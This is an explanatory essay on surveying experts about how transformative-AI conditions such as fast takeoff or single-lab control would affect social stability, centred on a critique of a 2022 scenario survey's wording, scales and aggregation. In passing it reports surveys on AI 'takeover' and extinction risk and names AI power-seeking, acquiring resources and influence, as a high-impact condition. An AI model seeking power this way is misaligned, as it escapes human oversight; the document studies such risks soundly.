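# Asking experts how transformative AI conditions would affect society, and the limits of ranking surveys

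## What it means to ask experts how AI conditions would affect society

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence ask experts, usually in surveys, how particular conditions would affect society. For example, they might ask whether society would become more or less stable, and by how much, if a single laboratory controlled the most advanced AI. Governments and companies are already deciding how fast to build AI and who may build it, and whether those decisions are wise depends partly on the answers. The method comes from older fields such as climate science and environmental health, where officials often have to act before conclusive evidence is available.

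The questions concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis, an AI scenario research group, prefers this term because it describes the effect on society without specifying what kind of machine causes it. AI that helped a totalitarian state defeat its rivals and hold power indefinitely would qualify, even if it fell well short of general human ability. Such a state might also be extremely stable, so a stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. Many surveys instead use a term about capability, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which roughly means AI able to do most human cognitive tasks, though the exact definition varies by survey.

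AI futures can differ along many dimensions, and each possible state of a dimension is a condition. One dimension is takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is one condition on that dimension, and a rise spread over decades is another. A separate dimension is who holds the technology, and one condition on it is concentrated control, in which a single laboratory, company or government programme holds the advanced AI.

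Experts can make two different kinds of judgement about a condition. A likelihood judgement is about how probable the condition is, and an impact judgement is about how much, and in which direction, it would change some outcome if it occurred.

Take two imaginary experts. Both put the chance of serious social instability at 20% if nobody gains concentrated control. The first thinks concentrated control improbable (10%) but dangerous, and expects it to raise the chance of instability to 50%. The second thinks it probable (60%) and nearly harmless, raising the chance only to 25%. Write C for concentrated control and read the vertical bar as "given". Each expert's overall chance of instability is then:

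P(unstable) = P(C) × P(unstable | C) + P(not C) × P(unstable | not C)

The first expert's overall chance of instability is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23, and the second's is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.23. A survey that asked only for this figure would show perfect agreement. Yet their impact judgements, 30 percentage points and 5, differ by a factor of six, so the first expert has a much stronger reason than the second to want concentrated control prevented.

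Surveys have combined judgements about how likely a scenario is with judgements about how bad it would be. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), had 1,345 AI researchers rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. But a respondent may have thought this scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show which.

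### Why researchers ask for judgement

No society has been through an AI transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, so researchers can't observe its effects or compare how societies fared under different arrangements of control. They can't run experiments either. History helps with parts of the problem, but someone still has to judge how closely an AI system resembles earlier technologies such as the steam engine. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) state in a preprint that there are no established methods for making such judgements well. Analysts therefore have to combine several noisy methods, such as extrapolating trends, applying economic models and asking experts.

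Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements where data are missing. It requires more of participants than an opinion poll does. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes it as a search for carefully reasoned judgements within the experts' own field, often expressed as probability distributions, and warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

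How well expert elicitation works depends on what the experts already know. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a Dutch case about *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that spreads between chicken carcasses during processing. The modellers needed coefficients that no experiment had measured and that the experts could not sensibly estimate. So they asked about quantities the experts knew well enough to judge, and calculated the coefficients from the answers. It is hard to see an equivalent for concentrated control of AI, because AI researchers have no familiar quantities from which to infer the stability of a society.

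On some subjects, there may be no one who knows enough to make informed predictions. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper Morgan drew on for the talk, separates these subjects from those that do have such experts. It is unsettled which group the social effects of AI belong to. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI's path, and social stability depends mostly on non-technical forces.

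Katja Grace, who leads a recurring survey of AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts, gives the best defence of asking anyway. In the group's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods, she argues that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already relies on some guess about its benefits and harms. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. That is a good reason to ask, but it is not evidence that the answers are accurate, and Grace calls them rough estimates. Knol and colleagues make a similarly modest case for elicitation in their own field, as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that policymakers can use until better research is available.

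### What the answers are for

To write a good question, a researcher has to know who will use the answer. People want expert judgements about AI conditions for at least three purposes, and each needs a different kind of question.

Forecasters want a probability or a quantity that someone can later check against events. "Society becomes less stable" is too vague, because two people could look at the same year and disagree about whether it happened. The question needs a measurable outcome and a date. If it concerns a condition, it also needs an "if" clause, which makes the answer a conditional forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue for more conditional questions. They say officials have underused forecasts partly because nobody can tell from a bare probability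 whether a given action would change it. They add that the field has few resolved forecasts, so there is little record by which to judge who forecasts well.

To set priorities, someone dividing a research budget among risks doesn't need exact probabilities but does need to be able to compare the risks. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers judged which routes to an AI catastrophe were most likely, and the organisers hoped the results would help decide which routes to study further. The researchers disagreed considerably. Asking only about likelihood was reasonable because every scenario was an existential risk, and so roughly as bad as the others. To compare conditions whose effects range from mild to catastrophic, the budget-holder also needs estimates of impact and, ideally, of how much difference the money could make.

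Scenario writers need a handful of distinct futures, each coherent enough to plan against, so they need to know which conditions would matter most and which could plausibly occur together. A scenario can include a condition that most experts think unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommend treating AI forecasts the same way. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports a 2022 survey that collected judgements of both impact and likelihood as material for scenarios.

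Answers gathered for one purpose often serve another badly. A ranking of conditions from most to least destabilising may be enough for a scenario writer choosing what to include. But it contains no number that a forecaster could score, and a budget-holder cannot tell from it whether the top condition is slightly worse than the second or ten times worse.

### A short history of impact questions

The most recent results below are from October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. All of these results are now interesting mainly for how researchers worded the questions.

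The oldest example is from the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom quote his brief account of the result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

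An early survey question that varied a condition dates from 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad rather than specialised ability. Respondents considered three possible builders of the first AI able to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human: an open source project, the United States military and a private company seeking profit. For each builder, they estimated the probability of an outcome that was bad for humanity. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted the questionnaire from earlier elicitations, chiefly one on how airborne particles affect the climate.

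Opinions varied widely. Four experts put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever the developer was. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most of the group thought that the developer mattered, but they did not agree on which was the most dangerous. A sample of 21 answers is too small to support strong conclusions, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary of the results, suggests that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive. Still, the survey's design comes closer to the question about a single laboratory than most later surveys do. Two years later the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, polled people at another conference. It asked separately who would build machine intelligence and how good or bad the ultimate consequences would be.

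Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey set the pattern for the next decade. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked 170 respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to judge "how positive or negative" its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave 24% to the best outcome and 18% to the worst.

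AI Impacts repeated the question almost word for word in its own surveys, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these surveys, from 2016. That survey's definition of HLMI was much more demanding because it required unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

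| Survey | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | – | – | 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 20% | 5% | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 10% | 5% | 9% |

Differences in who was surveyed, rather than falling alarm, probably explain a good part of the decade's drop in the last column. Müller and Bostrom combined four groups. People from AGI conferences gave the worst outcome an average probability of 24%, while highly cited AI authors gave it 8%, close to the 9% that Grace and colleagues obtained from 2,704 published researchers in 2023. The later respondents were also judging a more powerful machine.

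A bigger limitation for studying conditions is that these questions specify only one, that HLMI exists. Respondents had to make their own assumptions about how it arrives and who holds it. Müller and Bostrom did ask separately about speed, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of HLMI. That answer estimates how likely something like a fast takeoff is, but not how much better or worse it would make the outcome. An analyst could check whether respondents who expected a fast takeoff were also more pessimistic, but that would compare groups of respondents, not the outcomes they would expect with and without a fast takeoff.

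In 2023 AI Impacts added a question that varied the speed of AI development. It asked which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". Grace and colleagues found no majority for any answer. Of all respondents, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster".

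About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster, and the rest were content with the pace of 2023. The instruction about all projects helps because, without it, respondents might have pictured one country or company slowing down while its rivals raced ahead. They would then have been answering a question about control as well as speed.

The item captures only part of a judgement about impact, because it records which direction each respondent favoured but not how large they think the effect would be. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" may think the difference decides humanity's future or that it barely matters. The pace of progress over five years also differs from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens once AI reaches roughly human level.

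### The steps of the task

Knol and colleagues divide an expert elicitation into seven steps, starting with whether elicitation suits the uncertainty at hand. They expect organisers to loop back when a later step exposes a fault in an earlier one. For questions about AI conditions, the work comes down to five steps:

1. Define the condition and the outcome closely enough that all the respondents picture the same thing.
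2. Choose an answer format, such as a ranking, a rating or a probability.
3. Choose a panel, and decide whether its members may see one another's reasons and revise their answers, as they do in a Delphi study.
4. Combine the individual answers into a group result.
5. Judge how much that result can support.

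## A worked case: the 2022 survey on AI conditions

Kyle Kilian, a graduate student who had never run a survey, went through all five steps in about six months. He began the project for a master's thesis and wrote up the results with Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey. All three gave their affiliation as the National Intelligence University, which educates staff of the US intelligence agencies. They posted a preprint in November 2022 and published the paper in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

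The survey asked directly what a fast takeoff, or control by a single laboratory, would do to society. Much of the working material is also public. Kilian posted drafts of the questionnaire online and answered criticism in forum comments, so readers can see how the questions changed and what he thought went wrong.

### The framework

Kilian wanted the answers as input for general morphological analysis (GMA), a method that builds scenarios by combining one condition from each dimension and removing contradictory combinations. GMA usually relies on one small group of experts working together. Kilian and colleagues thought a small group suited established problems better than a subject with so much disagreement and so little firm knowledge, so they used a survey to reach more people.

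They drew up the framework by consulting specialists and reading AI research. It has 14 dimensions in three classes.

| Class | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability and generality; takeoff speed; diffusion (how widely advanced AI spreads); timeline; accelerants (what might suddenly speed up progress); paradigm (whether current machine learning methods are enough) |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics; dominant class of risk; main technical safety risk |
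| Control measures | Safety techniques; international governance; corporate safety governance; type of developer; region of the developer |

Each dimension has three or four conditions. Diffusion, for example, can be decentralised, with advanced AI open to anyone through open-source networks, or multipolar, with leading companies in several countries at about the same level. It can also be centralised, the paper's term for concentrated control.

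Kilian and colleagues usually give the total number of conditions as 47, but they twice give it as 42 and list 46 in their table of results. Their arithmetic supports 46. They calculate that choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations. This equals 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, which corresponds to four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three, for a total of 46. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect any of the scores.

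### The two questions

Respondents judged the likelihood and impact of each condition separately. For likelihood, they gave "your best assessment of the likelihood of the following condition occurring". For impact, they assumed that the condition had occurred and answered "what overall impact would you expect it to have on society and security?" This separation avoids the ambiguity of Grace and colleagues' question about concern.

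Both scales had five options. The likelihood options ran from very unlikely to very likely, and Kilian and colleagues adapted them from a risk-management toolkit by the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. They devised the impact scale themselves, with options running from "greatly increase" through "no effect" to "greatly decrease".

Kilian's survey materials were not always clear about what "increase" meant on the impact scale. In one version, a spreadsheet titled *AI Alternative Futures*, he told respondents that the scale measured changes in security, so "greatly increase" was the best possible rating for a condition. In a call for participants with the same title, he first described the scale as running from the greatest benefit to the greatest downside, but later as running "from greatly increase to decrease risk". Someone following the later description would have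 marked a dangerous condition "greatly increase", the reverse of what he intended. Readers cannot tell from the published averages whether anyone did this.

### The versions that circulated

Kilian kept revising the questionnaire between requests for help. An early version on the website SurveyMonkey, *Scenario Mapping*, had 16 dimensions. He later dropped one about the mindset most likely to lead to uncontrollable AI, whose three options were labelled arrogance, greed and prisoner's dilemma. In a forum post, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, he described a framework of 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, and noted that he had reworded the survey since his previous post. When he posted *AI Alternative Futures* (2022) on the forum LessWrong on 27 April 2022, the framework had 14 dimensions.

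People could answer using the spreadsheet, a second SurveyMonkey questionnaire (also called *AI Alternative Futures*), or a set of Google forms. What they judged depended on the version. One short Google form covered likelihood, another covered impact, and a longer one covered both.

| Version | Outcome to judge | Middle band for the arrival of HLMI | Length of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scenario Mapping* (SurveyMonkey) | Impact on civilisation | 20–50 years | Hours, days or months |
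| *AI Alternative Futures* (SurveyMonkey) | Positive or negative outcome, not specified further | 20–50 years | Months, days or hours |
| *AI Alternative Futures* (spreadsheet) | Society, technical safety and security | 20–40 years | Hours, days or months |
| Short impact form | Social stability, safety or international security | 20–50 years | Hours or days in the explanation; hours or weeks in the answer label |
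| Kilian and colleagues (published appendix) | Society and security | 20–40 years | Minutes, hours or days |

Some of these seemingly small differences change the question. In the spreadsheet, a takeoff lasting several months could count as fast or moderate, because the moderate options covered "months to years", but under the published definition it could not be fast. HLMI arriving after 45 years falls in the middle band of some versions and the last band of others. The short likelihood form used a band of 20–40 years and the short impact form used 20–50, so even someone who filled in both was judging two different conditions, but Kilian and colleagues list both averages under 20–40 years.

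*Definitions for Conditions*, a sheet that explained the options, had no entry for fast takeoff. Its entry for HLMI taking more than 50 years described arrival before 2040, evidently because the text was copied from the entry for under 20 years. The sheet defined HLMI as a system able to complete most of a human's cognitive tasks, but Kilian had used the term much more loosely in *Scenario Mapping*, for anything from transformational systems short of human-level generality up to superintelligence.

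The likelihood bands also differed between the SurveyMonkey forms and the spreadsheet. "Very likely" meant 80–95% on the forms, while the spreadsheet's top band was 91–100%, so an expert who thought a condition 85% likely would have had to choose a different option in each. The short likelihood form gave both sets of bands.

The most serious difference was in the instructions for dimensions where every condition looks bad. In the forum post about the 13-dimension version, Kilian asked respondents to rate each condition's effect on security and stability from "greatly increase" to "decrease", with "no effect" as an option. On the second SurveyMonkey form, he told respondents who thought all the conditions were negative to "choose the most or least of the group". The short impact form contained both kinds of instruction.

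Suppose a respondent thinks every takeoff speed would harm stability, but a slow takeoff only a little. If they judged each speed separately, they would mark slow takeoff "somewhat decrease". If they instead picked the best and worst of the four speeds, they might express the same opinion by marking slow takeoff "greatly increase", because it is the least harmful.

Several impact items also kept the wording of a likelihood question. For example, the item on developers in the second SurveyMonkey form had menus for both likelihood and impact, but its question was about who would "plausibly develop the first high-level machine intelligence". Respondents could easily have answered that question twice without considering impact.

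The record does not show whether Kilian pooled the answers from these versions. In the call for participants, he offered the two short forms and the original full version, and said he had no preference because any data would help. He planned to average all the responses for each condition and combine them in one master matrix, which suggests he at least intended to pool the versions he was offering together. But Kilian and colleagues describe a single survey and mention neither versions nor pooling, so nobody outside the project can tell how many answers came from each wording. Answers from *Scenario Mapping* would have been awkward to include, at least for takeoff speed, because that version had one moderate takeoff and the paper reports two.

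### Who answered

Kilian and colleagues looked for respondents in existential risk organisations, technology companies with AI safety teams, and universities and research groups that study AI risk. They also approached published machine learning researchers and risk analysts, and advertised on AI alignment forums and at existential risk conferences, including one at Stanford in 2022.

Respondents were anonymous and rated their own familiarity with the field at the end of the survey. Anyone who saw a forum post could follow the link, so the number of people invited is unknown and no meaningful response rate can be calculated. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

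Kilian asked people to save their completed copies of the spreadsheet in a shared online folder and not to overwrite anyone else's. Respondents could presumably have opened earlier copies before finishing their own, so their answers may not be independent.

The survey received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact. Kilian and colleagues think the impact questions may have been harder to answer with confidence because they required speculation and value judgements. Feedback from users supported this. They add that such "what if" reasoning comes more easily to people in policy, government and long-range risk analysis than to scientists.

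That is plausible, but the way Kilian distributed the survey could explain part of the gap. Under his forum name, Kakili, he mentioned a long version covering both scales and a short, easier version covering only likelihood. He also made a separate appeal for impact answers after asking for likelihoods, when data collection was about to close. Some people who gave only likelihoods may therefore never have seen an impact question.

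If Kilian and colleagues are right about the cause, the 42 are also not a random subset of the 79, because they would include more of the people who are comfortable speculating. Kilian also told participants they could skip any question, so some of the impact scores may rest on fewer than 42 answers.

### The impact scores

Kilian and colleagues report the average answer for each condition as a number between 0 and 1. These are the scores for most of the conditions in four of the dimensions.

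| Dimension | Condition | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Slow (decades or longer) | 0.20 |
| | Moderate, competitive (under ten years, expected and pursued for advantage) | 0.50 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled (under ten years, faster than expected) | 0.60 |
| | Fast (minutes to days) | 0.88 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | 0.40 |
| | Multipolar | 0.56 |
| | Centralised | 0.75 |
| Timeline | Over 40 years | 0.34 |
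| | 20–40 years | 0.59 |
| | Under 20 years | 0.78 |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation | 0.13 |
| | Monopolisation by technology companies | 0.71 |
| | AI arms race between countries | 0.86 |

A high score means that respondents expected the condition to damage stability and security. If the scores measured only the size of an effect, whether good or bad, cooperation between companies and governments would probably score high as a strong positive influence, but it has the lowest score in the table.

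A score of 0.5, the middle option, can be read as "no effect" only if respondents judged each condition separately. On that reading, they expected slow takeoff and decentralised AI to make society more stable. If they instead compared the conditions within each group, the 0.20 for slow takeoff shows only that they thought it the least harmful of the four speeds. A score of 0.50 is ambiguous in either case, because it could come from a panel that expected no effect or from one split between people expecting great benefit and people expecting great harm.

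With so few answers, chance alone could produce some of the gaps between averages. If, for illustration, individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of an average of 42 answers would be 0.3 / √42, or about 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two such averages, treated as independent, would be about 0.07. The gap of 0.68 between fast and slow takeoff is roughly ten times that, so chance could not plausibly explain it. The gap of 0.10 between the two moderate takeoffs is only about one and a half times the error. Those two conditions describe a similar pace and differ mainly in whether people saw the change coming, so the survey gives only weak evidence that respondents thought surprise would matter.

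This calculation doesn't account for who chose to answer or what they had read. Kilian and colleagues point out that fast takeoff underpins the standard account of AGI risk, set out by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People recruited from alignment forums would know that account well, so the 0.88 may partly measure its influence. The arms race score has a simpler problem. The survey's definition of an arms race stated that AI is militarised and conflict is more likely, which nearly gave respondents the answer.

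Even so, respondents consistently associated faster, earlier and more concentrated AI with more damage to stability, and the extremes within each dimension are far apart. Scenario writers can use these broad patterns, but a small difference, such as 0.75 for centralised diffusion against 0.71 for monopolisation, is much harder to defend as a finding.

### What Kilian and colleagues concluded

Kilian and colleagues mostly interpret the impact scores together with the likelihood scores. They put the most emphasis on power-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources and influence as a means to their goals. It averaged 0.84 for impact, and respondents also thought it fairly likely, which surprised the researchers. They put an AI arms race in the same high-impact, high-likelihood group. Fast takeoff and centralised diffusion scored high on impact but lower on likelihood. Both are part of the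 most severe of the paper's four scenarios, in which a secretive government or company programme outside the West makes an abrupt leap during an arms race.

The researchers do not offer these scenarios as predictions, and they call forecasting specific trajectories "untenable". Kilian had made a similar point to respondents on the second SurveyMonkey form, where he explained that he only needed values to outline a space of plausible futures. The researchers also state that the views are their own and not those of the US government.

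Kilian and colleagues nevertheless treat the answers as forecasts in places. They compare their timeline results with earlier surveys and infer that expectations of powerful AI have risen. They also see a decline in the belief that a single institution will develop and control advanced AI. Claims about what experts as a group expect, and how that has changed, need consistent wording and comparable samples, and the study had neither. The paper's disclaimer is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it doesn't cover these comparisons.

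### Kilian's own account of what went wrong

Kilian acknowledged the survey's faults while he was still collecting answers. In the call for participants, he warned that the impact questions were "especially difficult to judge" and told people to ignore any question that seemed oddly worded, because the ranking was what mattered. When a reader offered to fill it in, he joked that he was earning a doctorate in how not to run a survey and called this one "rather ambiguous".

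Kilian had particular trouble with takeoff speed. He originally wrote about six options, which distinguished controlled from uncontrolled fast takeoffs and included several speeds for a world of many specialised AI services, but he decided that these were far too many to rank. An adviser told him to cut the list to three, and he settled on four. He kept the distinction between expected and unexpected change for moderate takeoffs but had to drop it for fast ones, so "fast takeoff" covered both. When a forum commenter objected that the two would lead to very different worlds, he agreed. Fast takeoff, the takeoff speed option with the highest score, therefore combined two scenarios that Kilian himself considered different.

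He also concluded that he would not ask for likelihoods again, because he found that the word made people think about probabilities, which would have required more precise questions than his. A second survey on that plan would have left only the impact questions. Yet in the same exchange he described the likelihood answers as much more valuable than the impact answers, which he admitted were less clear.

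He still thought the exercise worthwhile, arguing that an AI researcher's view of whether deep learning could lead to AGI was "much more trustworthy than a random guess". But that example is a technical question, and the argument is much weaker for questions about social stability.

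## Defining the condition and the outcome

Two experts can expect the same events and still give opposite answers to a survey question. Suppose both expect a fast takeoff to bring a few years of riots, followed by decades of order under whoever controls the AI. A survey asks them how a fast takeoff would affect social stability. One answers "greatly decrease", thinking of the riots, while the other answers "greatly increase", thinking of the decades of order. The organisers record a sharp disagreement, and averaging the two answers gives "no effect", which neither expert believes.

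These experts differ only in the time period they had in mind. Most questions about AI conditions leave other details unspecified too, and any of these gaps can lead experts who agree to give different answers, or can hide a real disagreement.

### What counts as the condition

A label such as "fast takeoff" covers many possible events. The 2022 forms gave it several different lengths, but its circumstances matter as well. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of serious unrest is 30% after a fast takeoff that governments saw coming and 70% after one that took them by surprise. If s is the probability that a fast takeoff would be a surprise, then:

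P(unrest | fast takeoff) = s × 0.70 + (1 − s) × 0.30

An expert who thinks surprise is unlikely (s = 0.1) will answer 34%, and one who thinks it is nearly certain (s = 0.9) will answer 66%. The organisers meant to ask about impact, but the two experts agree completely about what each kind of takeoff would do. The 32-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely surprise is.

A survey can fix this by naming the circumstances, or by splitting the condition in two and asking about both. A condition also needs a threshold that people could recognise if it were crossed. Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds for officials who need to know when to revise their plans: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. A survey could define takeoff speed as the time between one such threshold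 and a higher one, though neither of the two defines a takeoff.

### Compared with what, and by when

An impact is a difference between two scenarios, but many survey questions describe only one. Suppose an expert puts the chance of serious unrest over ten years at 10% if AI stays as it is, 25% with a slow takeoff and 40% with a fast one. A slow takeoff raises the chance of unrest by 15 points compared with no further progress but lowers it by 15 points compared with a fast takeoff, so the expert could honestly call it destabilising or stabilising.

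"No fast takeoff" is an unclear baseline because it includes both a slow takeoff and no takeoff, and respondents will weight the two differently. It is safer to describe both the fast-takeoff world and the world it is being compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that described both of its scenarios. The institute's panel of AI experts, LEAP, forecast several kinds of harm, once assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

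Dates can be ambiguous in a similar way. One of Kilian's 2022 forms gave the frame of reference as an uncertain year between 2030 and 2100, so respondents could have had either the riots or the decades of order in mind. A fixed deadline removes that ambiguity but may treat conditions unequally. With a deadline of 2040, a takeoff in 2030 has nine more years to cause unrest than a takeoff in 2039. Counting from the takeoff is fairer, provided the question defines the day a slow takeoff begins.

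### Stability of what, and for whom

The word "stability" is unclear unless the question names what is stable. Kilian and colleagues discuss the stability of nuclear deterrence, of the international system and of society in a single paper, and these can move in opposite directions. A government that used AI to find and arrest protest organisers might secure its own rule while frightening its neighbours into rearming. A respondent who has to give one answer for "society and security" must weigh these two effects against each other, and readers can't tell from the answer how the respondent weighed them.

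Effects also differ between groups. If AI replaced most clerical work, a country could look calm on average while the cities that depended on that work did not. The protesters in the example above would probably not call their society more stable in any sense they valued.

### What is increasing

"Greatly increase" can refer to stability, to risk or to the size of an effect in either direction, and Kilian's materials allowed more than one of these readings. The damage from a mixed reading is easy to calculate. Let m be the average score that a group would give on a scale from 0 to 1 if everyone read it correctly, and let r be the share who read it backwards. If the people who misread the scale hold the same opinions as everyone else, then:

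reported average = (1 − r) × m + r × (1 − m)

If one respondent in five reads the scale backwards, a true average of 0.90 becomes 0.74 and a true average of 0.20 becomes 0.32. The gap between the two conditions shrinks from 0.70 to 0.42. The published averages would look like the views of a moderate panel, and readers could not detect the mistake from them.

### The objections under the 2022 post

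One reader of Kilian's call for impact judgements had taken part in a similar survey a few years earlier and doubted that this one would produce useful answers. The reader gave three reasons:

- The effect of a condition often depends on circumstances, such as whether people see a fast takeoff coming.
- People who work on AI governance mostly think about particular trajectories that they consider plausible or important, so they may have insight into only some combinations of conditions. They may also know about something narrower, such as the effects of AI development at one particular company.
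- A good answer would require working through many scenarios, and most respondents would not do that. They would give vague, intuitive guesses.

Kilian replied that he shared the scepticism about forecasting but only wanted to sort conditions into broad categories for his scenarios, such as unlikely but high-impact. He had explained elsewhere that without rankings the method would produce tens of millions of combinations, so even rough scores would help narrow them down.

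In *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, participants were told that the survey usually took less than ten minutes. That version had 43 conditions, each rated on two scales, which leaves about seven seconds for each of the 86 judgements. That is probably enough time to decide that an arms race is more dangerous than international cooperation, and placing a condition in a broad category takes little longer. Averaging the responses is a decent answer to the complaint that respondents are guessing, but it cancels out only the errors that differ from person to person. If most respondents guess from the same familiar story, the average will reflect that story.

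The reply does much less to answer the objection about circumstances. Putting fast takeoff into a category still requires knowing which fast takeoff is meant. Kilian could say that the circumstances come back later, when the method pairs each condition with every other. But Kilian and colleagues calculated the score for a pair by averaging the scores of its two members. Here is what that gives for four pairs, using their published impact scores:

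| | Cooperation (0.13) | Arms race (0.86) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff (0.20) | 0.165 | 0.530 | 0.365 |
| Fast takeoff (0.88) | 0.505 | 0.870 | 0.365 |

Averaging forces the difference to be the same in both rows, as if an arms race mattered equally at every takeoff speed. The reader objected that one condition can change the effect of another. Kilian hoped to hold a workshop where experts would judge the pairs directly, which would have met the objection, but the paper doesn't describe one.

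He asked about separate elements rather than whole trajectories because he hoped to find combinations that nobody had considered, and experts who describe whole trajectories tend to describe the well-known ones. But respondents can't picture a fast takeoff without picturing a world around it. If most of them imagined a secretive laboratory, the score of 0.88 describes a fast takeoff in a secretive laboratory, and the method then reuses it in scenarios where AI is open to everyone. The reader suggested asking people for their own models and expected trajectories. A simple compromise would be to keep the separate items and ask after each one what the respondent was imagining.

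### A condition as evidence and as a cause

A precisely worded question can still have two readings. "If there is a fast takeoff, how likely is unrest?" may mean "if you learned that a fast takeoff had happened, how likely would you think unrest was?" This is the conditional reading, in which the takeoff is evidence about the world. The question may also mean "if someone made the takeoff fast, how likely would unrest become?" This causal reading is about the effect of changing the world by making the takeoff fast.

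Suppose an AI arms race has a probability of 0.8 given a fast takeoff and 0.3 otherwise. Unrest has a probability of 0.5 with an arms race and 0.2 without one, whatever the takeoff speed. Then:

P(unrest | fast) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

P(unrest | not fast) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

An expert who believes these numbers should report that unrest is 15 percentage points more likely given a fast takeoff, even though speed itself has no effect on unrest. Once the expert knows whether there is an arms race, also knowing the takeoff speed doesn't change the probability of unrest.

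Whether slowing AI down would prevent unrest depends on why arms races and fast takeoffs occur together. Countries in an arms race might cause a fast takeoff by cutting corners, in which case forcing a slower takeoff would change neither the race nor the unrest. If a fast takeoff instead frightens countries into an arms race, a slower one would prevent some races and some of the unrest they cause. The table compares the two explanations, assuming the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 0.4. The overall chance of an arms race is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the overall chance of unrest is 0.35.

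| Chance of unrest if... | Arms race causes fast takeoff | Fast takeoff causes arms race |
|---|---|---|
| an observer learns that takeoff is fast | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| an observer learns that takeoff is not fast | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| someone makes takeoff fast | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| someone prevents a fast takeoff | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The top two rows are the same under both explanations, so a government cannot tell from answers to the conditional question which explanation is right. The government needs the information in the bottom two rows.

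The most thorough argument about this problem concerns futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets. Traders bet on an outcome under each option, and the organisers cancel the bets on any option that nobody adopts. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that these markets give conditional probabilities, while decisions require causal ones. In a market on whether there would be nuclear war if Donald Trump ordered a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting, but also what the order revealed about Trump's mood and what else he might do in that mood. The price would therefore not measure the effect of the no-fly zone alone.

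*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example that works like the left-hand column of the table. Who leads North Korea affects both the result of an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack, so the election result is correlated with an attack even though it doesn't affect the risk.

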